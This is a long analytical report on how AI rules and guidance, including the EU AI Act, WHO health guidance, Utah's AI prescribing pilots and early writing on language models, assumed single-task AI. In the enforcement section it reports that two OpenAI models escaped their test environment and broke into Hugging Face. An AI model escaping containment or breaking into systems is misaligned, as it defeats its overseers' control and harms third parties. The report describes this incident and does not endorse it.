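Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2023. The final Act distinguishes a model from the systems that companies build on it, and gives the model's provider duties that apply whatever the model's purpose. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", such as the risk that they could help with large cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations carries systemic risk.

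| Duty of the model's provider | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model and try to make it misbehave | No | No | Yes |
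| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against attackers | No | No | Yes |

An open-source model with systemic risk belongs in the last column.

Legislators also fixed the rule on new uses. If someone changes the purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that it becomes high-risk, *Article 25* of the final Act makes them the provider of the resulting system. The original provider loses that status for that system but, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* guide, must cooperate and supply the necessary information. The company selling legal research software can now ask the model's developer for help.

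Adapting a model does not usually make a company responsible for the model itself. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, summarises the Commission's July 2025 advice that a company modifying a model becomes a model provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Even then, it is responsible only for its own modification. So a firm that trains a model a little further on court judgments could be the provider of a high-risk system without being the provider of the model inside it.

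The clerk at the web page remains a difficult case because typing a legal question may not change the purpose of a chatbot that its maker offers for almost anything. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* also describes intended purpose as a poor fit for ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and raises the question of who should check a general-purpose system used for a high-risk task.

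A smaller change, in the transparency rules, shows how much the legislators' picture of AI had shifted. The 2021 version covered AI that generates or manipulates images, audio and video. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, the final version, also covers text.

The Act only outlines the duties for models. Legislators asked the AI Office, a new department of the Commission, to organise the drafting of a Code of Practice with the details, and nearly a thousand people and organisations took part. The AI Office published the Code on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code or in some other way. More than twenty companies have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and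 security.

The Code is easier to revise than the Act, which matters when models change every few months. But it gives companies less legal certainty than a formal technical standard would. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), a company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply, a presumption the Code can't provide. The Commission had not yet asked anyone to write such a standard for general-purpose models.

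### Enforcement begins and the high-risk rules wait

The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

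The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, reports this in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He called the Office's approach before August "very cooperative" and thought it now expected providers to have their documents ready. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models.

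It is uncertain whether the Office can do the technical work. It employs more than 125 people, but the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI alone may create a lot of work for that unit. In July, the company confirmed that two of its models had got out of their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

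The EU has delayed the older part of the law. The rules for systems on the high-risk list were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on EUR-Lex, the EU's official record. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first set of rules would have applied.

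A lack of technical standards was one reason. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. National governments were slow too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be its contact for market supervision.

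Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus mostly cosmetic. She thinks that the Act asks too much of providers of high-risk systems and that the EU has only postponed the problem. If she is right, the problem is that the duties are too demanding, which has little to do with language models. The delay isn't evidence for or against the idea of an intended purpose either, since slow committees would also have held up a law about loan scorers. It does mean that nobody has yet seen the full 2021 design in operation, even for the systems it fits best. The chapter that legislators added for general-purpose models came into force first.

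### Was the law built on the wrong unit?

Boine and Rolnick argue that the Commission built the whole text around end uses and intended purposes, so adding rules for general-purpose models was like fitting "a square peg into a round hole". They wrote in 2023, before the final deal, but their objection also applies to the finished law, because most of the Act still refers to a purpose and one chapter doesn't.

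Uuk argues that people saw the gap within months and that the legislators revised the text as the technology changed. He rejects the story that ChatGPT caught the EU unprepared and exposed an obsolete law. He has a stake in this account, because his institute lobbied for the change and he helped to shape the provisions.

The Council's documents support Uuk's dates. Boine and Rolnick write that policymakers noticed the gap after ChatGPT's wide release, but the Slovenian text dealt with general-purpose AI a year earlier. The text fits less well with Uuk's description of steady adaptation. He presents it as an early hint that such systems might need their own treatment, but it proposed exempting their developers. The governments had recognised the problem and chosen, for the time being, not to regulate those developers. Uuk acknowledges that ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to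 ignore".

The legislators were also lucky that the Act was still a draft when ChatGPT appeared. Had they finished it in the summer of 2022, the Commission could have used the powers it described as flexible to add another use to the list, but it would have needed a new law to create duties for a model without a specific use. The damage might have been limited, since the Omnibus, which began in 2025, shows that the EU can amend the Act in about a year when governments want to. Still, the episode is better evidence that slow legislation can be useful than that the 2021 text was adaptable.

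Wang and colleagues argue that rules should still target uses and impacts, not models, which puts them on neither side of this dispute. They distrust tests of a model alone for the same reason. Nobody can tell from GPT-3 alone whether a judge will receive a misleading summary, because that depends on the instruction, the documents and whether anyone checks the answer.

This argument helps to locate the fault in the 2021 proposal. The Commission said it was regulating uses, but the duties depended on the use a provider had announced. The announced use matches the actual use for a loan scorer, but not for a language model. A law could instead attach duties to whatever an organisation does with AI, so that a court using a chatbot for legal research would have to check its reliability regardless of the purpose the provider had stated. Such a rule would still work for general-purpose models. The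 Slovenian text moved towards it, and Article 25 partly follows this approach.

Rules about uses have two weaknesses. First, the organisation that chooses the use often can't find out how the model was trained or how it fails, so the developer needs a duty to share what it knows. Wang and colleagues could accept that duty, because it helps the people who assess the use. Second, rules that apply only once a model has a use can come too late. The break-in at Hugging Face is therefore harder to reconcile with their position, because nobody had deployed the two models for a stated use and the danger came from what the models were able to do.

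The final Act is therefore more sensible than the image of the square peg suggests. It mostly requires developers of ordinary models to hand over information, and it reserves tests of the model itself for the few that might do large-scale harm. For discrimination, bad legal research and most of the other harms the Commission had in mind in 2021, it is still better to regulate the use than the model. The Act's largest gap is the private use of chatbots, where there is no deployer whose use the high-risk rules could govern. Only the duties on the model's provider, the transparency rules and the outright bans apply.

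### What survives of the 2021 design

Most of the European Commission's structure is still there. The Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, from banned practices down to minimal or no risk. The high-risk uses still include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Providers of these systems must still state an intended purpose, and will have to test the systems for that purpose once the postponed rules apply. This part of the design still suits task-specific AI such as a bank's loan scorer.

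The bans have also lasted well, because they describe what someone does to other people. The 2021 proposal prohibited four practices, including the scoring of citizens by public authorities and the use of AI to exploit vulnerable groups. A ban on exploiting children applies to a chatbot as well as to a talking toy. The Act now prohibits nine practices. The latest addition, in force since 2 December 2026, covers AI that generates child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The updating powers the Commission proposed in 2021 covered the list of high-risk uses but not the bans, so this addition had to wait for the Omnibus.

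## Health guidance before and after patients had chatbots

Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a rash falls into the largest gap in the EU AI Act, because no organisation is deploying the system. Health authorities also had to consider such users. The World Health Organization (WHO) published general guidance on AI in June 2021 and further guidance on the models behind chatbots in January 2024. Both had the same lead writer and largely the same expert group, so the differences between them mostly reflect what changed between 2021 and 2024.

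The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), another UN agency, later reissued the first text as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). The second text, the World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), has the same main title but deals with large multi-modal models, which can take in and produce several kinds of data, such as text and images. WHO counts large language models among them.

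### What WHO assumed in 2021

In 2021, twenty experts agreed on six principles for AI in health: it should protect people's autonomy, promote well-being and safety, be transparent and explainable, ensure someone is accountable, treat people equitably, and be responsive and sustainable. These principles are too broad to assume much about technology, but the explanations that follow them do make such assumptions.

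On safety, WHO asked designers to meet regulators' requirements for "well-defined use cases or indications" (an indication is the condition a treatment or device is meant for). On accountability, it wrote that "AI technologies perform specific tasks" and that people need a clear specification of those tasks. WHO stated the single-task assumption more openly here than most texts of the period did.

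It fitted the systems WHO described. One of them predicts whether a newborn will need resuscitation, and the ITU text gives its sensitivity as 77% and its specificity as 95%. This means the system flags 77 of every 100 babies who need help and wrongly flags 5 of every 100 who don't. A hospital can use those two numbers to decide whether the system is good enough. No such pair of numbers exists for a chatbot that a parent asks about a fever, then the dose of a medicine, and then whether to call an ambulance.

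The experts expected patients with chronic diseases to use chatbots for self-care, and they observed that the pandemic had increased chatbot use. WHO and many health ministries had released symptom checkers, which ask a series of questions and advise whether to seek a test or a doctor. The experts also knew that people were getting AI health services through schools, employers and social media. They wrote that many self-care apps fall into a "grey zone" between clinical products, which regulators examine closely, and wellness products, which they don't. The deployment assumption was therefore much weaker here than in New York's hiring law. But the chatbots WHO described were products for health care, unlike general chatbots that also answer medical questions.

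In 2024, WHO defended its earlier text by writing that in 2021 there was "no evidence" that such models would be widely available so soon, or that people would apply them to clinical care. This is fair on availability, since ChatGPT was released 17 months later. The defence is weaker for the sentence about specific tasks, because the GPT-3 results were a year old by June 2021 and Stanford's AI Index had reported them in March. WHO had instead adopted the OECD's 2019 definition of AI and left open whether AI would "advance beyond narrow tasks" in health.

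The experts were more careful about the limits of what they could predict. They wrote that applications "not yet envisaged" would emerge and that WHO might update the guidance to keep pace. WHO updated it less than three years later.

### What WHO kept and what it changed

| Subject | June 2021 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | "AI technologies perform specific tasks" | The models "can be used in numerous tasks" |
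| Safety | "well-defined use cases or indications" | "well-defined uses or indications" |
| Users | "appropriately trained people" | "appropriately trained people" |
| Patients' own use | An emerging trend, including chatbots for self-care | One of five main uses, with its own list of risks |
| Care outside the health system | A "grey zone" of lightly regulated apps | The same grey zone, now with general chatbots in it |
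| Practical advice for | Developers, health ministries, health-care providers | Developers, providers, deployers, governments |

WHO kept all six principles and called them still relevant, but they are so broad that this is weak evidence of their durability. The explanations of the principles are a better test, and they held up less well. WHO's 2024 summary of the accountability principle omits the sentence about specific tasks, but still requires that "appropriately trained people" use AI under appropriate conditions. In the same document, WHO observed that individuals have had no training in using these models and may not realise that the answers can be wrong. A hospital can train its nurses, but nobody trains a person at home with a rash, so the condition cannot be met in the case that prompted the new guidance.

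WHO identified the main change when it wrote that the models have much the same applications in health as other AI, but that how they "are accessed and used is new". Patients could already look up symptoms with a search engine, but that gave them several pages to compare, whereas a chatbot gives a single confident-sounding answer that a layperson has little means of checking. WHO also worried that patients would disclose private information, that a persuasive chatbot could manipulate them, and that they would see clinicians less often. A less obvious worry is that patients whose experience is missing from the training data may describe an illness in terms the model does not recognise, and its answer may steer them away from care they need.

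The most practical change was to divide responsibility among three parties. A developer trains the general model. A provider builds a health product on it, which is a narrower meaning of "provider" than in the EU AI Act. A deployer, such as a hospital or a health ministry, offers the product to staff or patients. WHO tried to give each duty to the party able to carry it out:

- Only the developer can choose and disclose the training data, so it answers for their quality and for whether it obtained them lawfully.
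- The provider carries more of the burden the further its product departs from the original model.
- The deployer must not use the product where it knows the product is unsuitable, must warn people of known risks, and may have to withdraw it.

The practical advice of 2021 was for developers, ministries and health-care providers, with no separate category for companies that build on someone else's model.

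One company can also fill all three roles, as when a developer offers its chatbot directly to the public. That company is then the deployer for the person with the rash. WHO's guidance thus addresses a gap that the EU left open, but it is not binding. Such a company would also struggle to avoid unsuitable settings when it does not know who is using the chatbot or why.

WHO partly addressed that difficulty. A developer that doesn't want its model used for medicine can block medical questions, or attach a clear warning and direct people to proper help. If it does neither, WHO holds it responsible for the medical use. The developer can't avoid responsibility by not saying what the model is for, as it could have under the EU's 2021 proposal. Blocking questions has a drawback, though, because some people who ask a chatbot have no doctor to ask instead.

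### Was a wide range of tasks "not yet proven"?

WHO also made a technological assumption in its 2024 guidance. In the executive summary, WHO described the models' ability to accomplish a wide range of tasks and purposes as "not yet proven". But in the introduction, it wrote that they can do numerous tasks, including some they were not explicitly trained for, whereas older medical AI can do only what its training data and labels define.

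The introduction was right, because Brown and colleagues had published their results with GPT-3 more than three years earlier, and by January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, who could choose their own tasks. As a statement about the range of tasks, "not yet proven" was already out of date when WHO published it.

WHO may have meant that nobody had proved the models could do these tasks to a medical standard, a claim that is much easier to defend. Several models had passed the US medical licensing examination, but WHO pointed out that passing a written test is not the same as providing safe care. In one study WHO cites, language models summarising a simple set of facts made something up 3% to 27% of the time, depending on the model.

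In another study, independent evaluators compared answers from qualified doctors and a ChatGPT-based chatbot to 195 questions that people had posted on an online forum. They preferred the chatbot's answers in nearly 80% of cases. This is good evidence that the chatbot wrote better replies, at least to questions of that kind, but much weaker evidence about health, because the evaluators judged the text and nobody observed what patients did after reading it. The chatbot was also given questions that were already written. At home, the result depends on which symptoms the person thinks to mention and whether they understand the reply. WHO warned that people without medical training can misuse even correct information.

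Results from clinics were less favorable. Some US health systems had a model draft replies to patients' messages using the patient's record, and staff had to edit the drafts heavily. All of these findings come from models available before 2024, so the error rates can't be used to estimate those of current models. With a model of any age, though, a good answer does not guarantee a good outcome.

WHO's doubt about general abilities did little harm, because none of its main recommendations relied on it. Its 2021 recommendation that designers build AI systems "to perform well-defined tasks" caused more trouble when WHO repeated it in 2024 for developers of large multi-modal models. Developers cannot follow this advice and still build a general-purpose model. The duty is sensible, but WHO should have given it to providers, who can, for example, build a product that only summarises discharge letters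 and test how often it leaves out a medicine.

The techniques it suggested for carrying out the duty work better than the duty itself, because they don't require a list of everything the model will do. In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its product has failed and works backwards to possible causes. In red teaming, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

### Medical devices and the maker's claim

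WHO guidance is voluntary, but medical device laws are binding. These laws depend heavily on what the maker says a product is for, as does the EU AI Act through its concept of "intended purpose". If a company sells an app for detecting skin cancer, a regulator can treat the app as a medical device and demand evidence that it can detect skin cancer.

WHO quotes one regulator's view on when the new models count as medical devices. A model is unlikely to count if it is meant only for general purposes and its developer makes no medical claim. It probably does count if a company develops or adapts it for medicine, or claims that it can serve a medical purpose.

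A test based on the maker's claims worked well for task-specific software. By the time of WHO's second text, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of them for only one or two narrow tasks. But the maker of a general chatbot can advertise help with writing and research while users ask it about moles. The chatbot may give much the same answer as a medical app, but only the app's maker has to prove anything to the regulator.

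Lawyers disagree about how much weight a regulator should give to what a product actually does when its maker claims no medical purpose for it. WHO also cites an analysis which concluded that chatbots that give medical advice are likely to be medical devices under both EU and US rules, that the chatbots of the time would probably fail to meet the requirements, and that a disclaimer does not exempt a clinical tool.

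While the dispute continued, WHO urged governments to identify the apps in the grey zone, set common standards for them, and keep those that fail away from the public. It also recommended consumer protection law, which can deal with misleading or manipulative chatbots whether or not they are medical devices. WHO suggested that governments could stop chatbots from using phrases such as "I think", which encourage people to credit them with human qualities. Utah has a law of this general type, which since 2025 has required mental health chatbots to disclose what they are and has limited what they may do with personal information, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

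### Utah lets AI prescribe

Utah has also gone beyond advice by letting its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relax a state rule for one company for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. Lawyers call this a regulatory sandbox. WHO had recommended sandboxes in 2024 for testing models in real clinics, and said prescribing was a higher-risk function that should require stronger proof.

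In January 2026, Utah announced that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The AI may renew only existing prescriptions, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

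The plan had three phases. In the first, a physician would approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. In the second, the AI would send renewals itself and a physician would check each one soon afterwards. In the third, physicians would check only a random sample.

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They feared that the AI would authorise renewals without enough clinical oversight. The state refused the next day, on the grounds that physicians were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). This addressed the concern about the pilot as it ran in April, but not about its later phases.

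After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where the AI and the physicians disagreed, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later.

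Utah then tightened the condition for leaving the first phase. Originally, the company needed 250 prescriptions in total. Since the approved lists in Utah's pilots run to as many as 200 medicines, that could have meant little more than one prescription for each. Each group of medicines now needs 250 of its own. Even this is a modest test for rare errors. If the true rate of serious error is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 250 independent renewals is $(1-p)^{250}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

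$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/250} \approx 1.2\%$$

Even if 250 renewals contain no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about one in 83, at the usual 95% confidence level. This is why physicians' continued checks in the second phase matter.

In October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began using AI to issue first prescriptions, for mild acne in adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI examines photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and can choose only from pre-approved topical treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them daily, after they are issued. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations.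 At 96%, a physician would disagree with about 20 of those 500 prescriptions after the patients already had them, which may be tolerable for an acne cream but would not be for a heart drug.

WHO's experts in 2021 would have recognized the design of both pilots. Each agreement covers one company, one product and one defined set of tasks, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it began with renewals because "the task is narrow". A licensed physician's name is on every prescription, and the company must insure itself or buy malpractice cover. The single-task assumption holds here because the state made it a condition of the agreement. The arrangement would work even if the product used a general-purpose model, since physicians check the finished product on the tasks it is allowed to do.

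State approval does not change federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor who had reviewed WHO's 2021 guidance, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises questions about whether the system is a medical device, whether it needs FDA review before going on the market, and whether an AI may prescribe at all. Utah says its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority, which leaves those questions to the FDA.

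Rules based on claims can therefore put more scrutiny on a narrow, supervised product than on a general chatbot. Nolla named the condition it treats, limited its AI to a short list of creams and put a physician in charge. Naming a medical use raised the question of whether it needs federal approval. A general chatbot can discuss the same acne, and a heart condition in the next message, with no such limits. It is less risky in one respect, because it cannot issue a prescription. But a maker that claims no medical use for its chatbot may never have to show a device regulator how good the chatbot's advice is.

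## What was written about language models before ChatGPT

While lawmakers and health officials were drafting rules for task-specific AI, a smaller group was writing about language models. None of them assumed that AI needs a body or that each system has one task, and they correctly described many of the later harms. They were wrong about how people would get access to the models and how capable the models would become.

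### The staged release of GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions and withheld the training data and training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the largest version to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts.

In May 2019, OpenAI called its plan for GPT-2 a staged release, which meant publishing the models from smallest to largest and pausing after each to study the effects. It published versions with 124 million, 355 million and 774 million parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) in February, May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. Research and security partners received the larger versions early.

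People disagreed at the time about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) argued for release, a position it said had received little careful attention.

OpenAI reported its findings after six months. Researchers at Cornell University had shown people news articles written by GPT-2, and 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects human selection as well as GPT-2's writing.

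Software for detecting machine-written text was right about 90 to 95% of the time, and OpenAI thought a usable detector would need 99.9% or more. To see why, suppose a website checks a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, with a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts were written by people. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time catches 9,990 machine-written posts and wrongly flags 990 human ones.

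OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. The delay still had a purpose, because OpenAI had acknowledged in February that others could reproduce its work and had only hoped to limit how many did so at first. Some of the other developers also held back their largest models.

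OpenAI (2024) later explained that it released the full GPT-2 model because it had not observed significant misuse. That is weak evidence of safety, because a developer can't see what people do with a model they run on their own computers. GPT-2 may also not have been capable enough to be worth misusing.

The plan relied on the assumption that a developer controls a model by deciding whether to publish it. Only the developer and its partners can use the model before publication, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. This was true of GPT-2, apart from the replications, but OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through an API.

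### Hosted access moves the point of control

OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights, the numbers that make up the model. From June 2020 it ran the model on its own computers, and customers' programs sent text to it over the internet and received text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: it needed the revenue, most companies could not afford to run so large a model themselves, and it could restrict access later if a use turned out to be harmful.

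OpenAI's customers had to pass a review before launching an application. The reviewers asked who would use it, how risky it was, and how open-ended it was. OpenAI considered open-ended applications, such as a web page where anyone can generate any amount of text on any subject, especially prone to misuse. A tool that drafts an email for a shop assistant to check is more constrained.

OpenAI could monitor use and cut off a customer at any time, so control no longer depended on a single decision. But the review again relied on a form of the deployment assumption, because it worked only if each use came through a customer who could describe it in advance.

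OpenAI also learned things from hosting GPT-3 that it could not have learned if people had downloaded the model. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study found that the limit had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger.

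Eight months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, an open-ended application whose users could type whatever they liked. They dealt with OpenAI directly, with no customer in between to describe how the model would be used. OpenAI instead controlled use through the model's training, filters, and individual accounts. OpenAI says it worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The companies could not have done this if the hackers had been running their own copies.

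Hosting protects a model only while its weights stay secret. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Other developers publish their weights deliberately. After the Chinese company DeepSeek narrowed OpenAI's lead, OpenAI planned to publish the weights of a language model again. An executive at the software company Databricks explained the plan to Fortune (2025) by saying that a bank, for instance, may want to run a model on its own computers so that customer data never leaves them.

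As in 2019, developers of these open-weight models have to guard against misuse before publication, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. OpenAI therefore recommends first testing the kinds of modified versions a malicious person might create. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights in November 2026. According to The Next Web, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

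OpenAI's 2019 assumption failed for hosted models but still holds for open-weight ones. A rule about publication needs to specify which kind of model it covers.

### Stochastic parrots

In March 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models can be too big. One co-author, Margaret Mitchell, had earlier proposed model cards. The paper made several separate claims, which later debates often treated as one.

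Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The procedure was a poor example because it included an automated search through many possible designs. Later in 2021, David Patterson and colleagues at Google calculated that Google's own design search had emitted about 3 tonnes, though they estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes.

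Bender and colleagues also warned that running a popular model might eventually use more energy than training it. The concern about energy use has held up better than the earlier figure. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would roughly double their consumption by 2030, mainly because of AI.

**Undocumented training data.** The developers of GPT-2 collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were under 30. Filtering narrowed the selection further. The makers of another dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly about sex, and so probably lost many pages written by gay and transgender people.

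Bender and colleagues recommended that developers budget for documentation and collect only as much text as they could document. Developers collected far more. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of a model's training content, which is a weak version of the proposal. The proposal is specific and doesn't depend on what models can do, but anyone who followed it strictly could hardly have built today's large models, a consequence Bender and colleagues would probably have accepted.

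Writers on AI ethics before ChatGPT expected language models to reproduce and amplify the prejudices of their training text. In the hiring experiment by Gao, Jiang and Yan, only the oldest model favoured white names. Web text is therefore not the only influence on a model's bias, since developers train the model further before release. Their warning that auditors can find only the biases they think to look for has held up better. American auditors, for example, might test for racial and sex bias but not think of caste.

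A related worry was that models would preserve outdated attitudes because even large companies could not afford to retrain them often enough. The assumption about retraining failed. Companies now replace their models several times a year, although some replacements reuse an older base.

Bender and colleagues argued that people reading a model's output imagine somebody who meant it, as they do with any sentence, although nobody is accountable for its truth. They cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a translation system turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent, so readers had no sign that anything was wrong.

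Later cases fit this description closely. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The decisions looked real, and the lawyers had not checked that they existed.

### What the paper got wrong about ability

Bender and colleagues based their claim about ability on a definition of a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text. Such text contains only form, meaning the words and their order, and not what the words refer to. They concluded that a language model succeeds only at tasks it can do by manipulating form, and that no "actual language understanding" takes place. They described it as "a stochastic parrot" that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to combine.

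Writers who doubted that language models understood text had evidence. Some models of the time had scored well on tests of understanding by exploiting accidental clues. If the correct answers in a test happen to contain the word "not" more often than the wrong ones, a model can do well without following the argument. When researchers removed such clues, the scores fell.

Language models have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, an old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. This matters for the argument about fluency because a human reader may find meaning in nonsense that sounds coherent, but a proof checker tests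 each step by fixed rules, regardless of style. The model also can't have copied the solution from its training text, because no one had found it.

A defender of the paper could reply that current models fall outside its definition, since developers no longer train them only to predict text, or that mathematics turned out to require only form. Either reply might save the claim about understanding, which is partly a question of what the word means. But the claim would then not help readers predict which tasks a model will fail at, which is what many had used it for.

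The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, describes how "stochastic parrot" became a slogan people used to end arguments about future models. Its article *Why No One Wants AI Ethics Anymore* quotes a warning from Kristian Lum, a researcher on algorithmic fairness. She accepted that language models make stupid mistakes, but thought anyone with a ChatGPT account could see how powerful they were, and that critics who denied it would lose credibility. She also thought that if the models were powerful, research on their risks was more urgent.

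Emily Bender and her co-authors defended "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in a joint statement in March 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They pointed out that they had already proposed some of the letter's better ideas in 2021, such as watermarks for synthetic text. They wrote that the harms come from the people and companies that deploy the systems, and asked for rules on transparency and accountability. This is a good defence of most of the paper, because its points about cost, data and accountability don't depend on the models being weak. It doesn't support the paper's claim about what the models can do, which Bender has continued to make. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots machines for extruding synthetic text.

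### One model, many uses

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, published by researchers at Stanford University in August 2021, introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that people adapt to many tasks. Its most useful observation is that everything built on such a model inherits the model's defects. If a model confuses two medicines with similar names, a pharmacy's chatbot, a hospital's summarising tool and an insurer's claims software may all make the same mistake. Separate audits of the three products might each find it, but only the model's developer can correct it in the model itself.

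The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, left out developers of general-purpose models that other companies build on. "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models", a Stanford report published that August, introduced the term "foundation models". The European Parliament adopted the term in 2023, when it added rules for these developers to its version of the Act.

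Stanford's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* also improves on OpenAI's plan for staged release by recommending that a neutral third party choose who receives early access. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer chose, so an auditor who published an embarrassing result might fear losing access. The recommendation also works for hosted models, where the company can still close an auditor's account.

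### Twenty-one risks

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) gave the most thorough list of risks from the period. It sorted 21 risks into six areas and marked each as already observed or only anticipated. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They worked on the paper from autumn 2020 to summer 2021 and published it that December, a year before ChatGPT became popular.

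| Risk area | Observed | Anticipated | An example from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | 0 | GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases |
| Information hazards | 1 | 2 | A Korean chatbot gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers |
| Misinformation | 3 | 0 | A medical chatbot told a fictitious patient to commit suicide |
| Malicious uses | 0 | 4 | A scammer has a model imitate a relative |
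| Human-computer interaction | 1 | 2 | An anxious user asks a chatbot for therapy |
| Automation, access and environment | 2 | 2 | Companies automate customer service |

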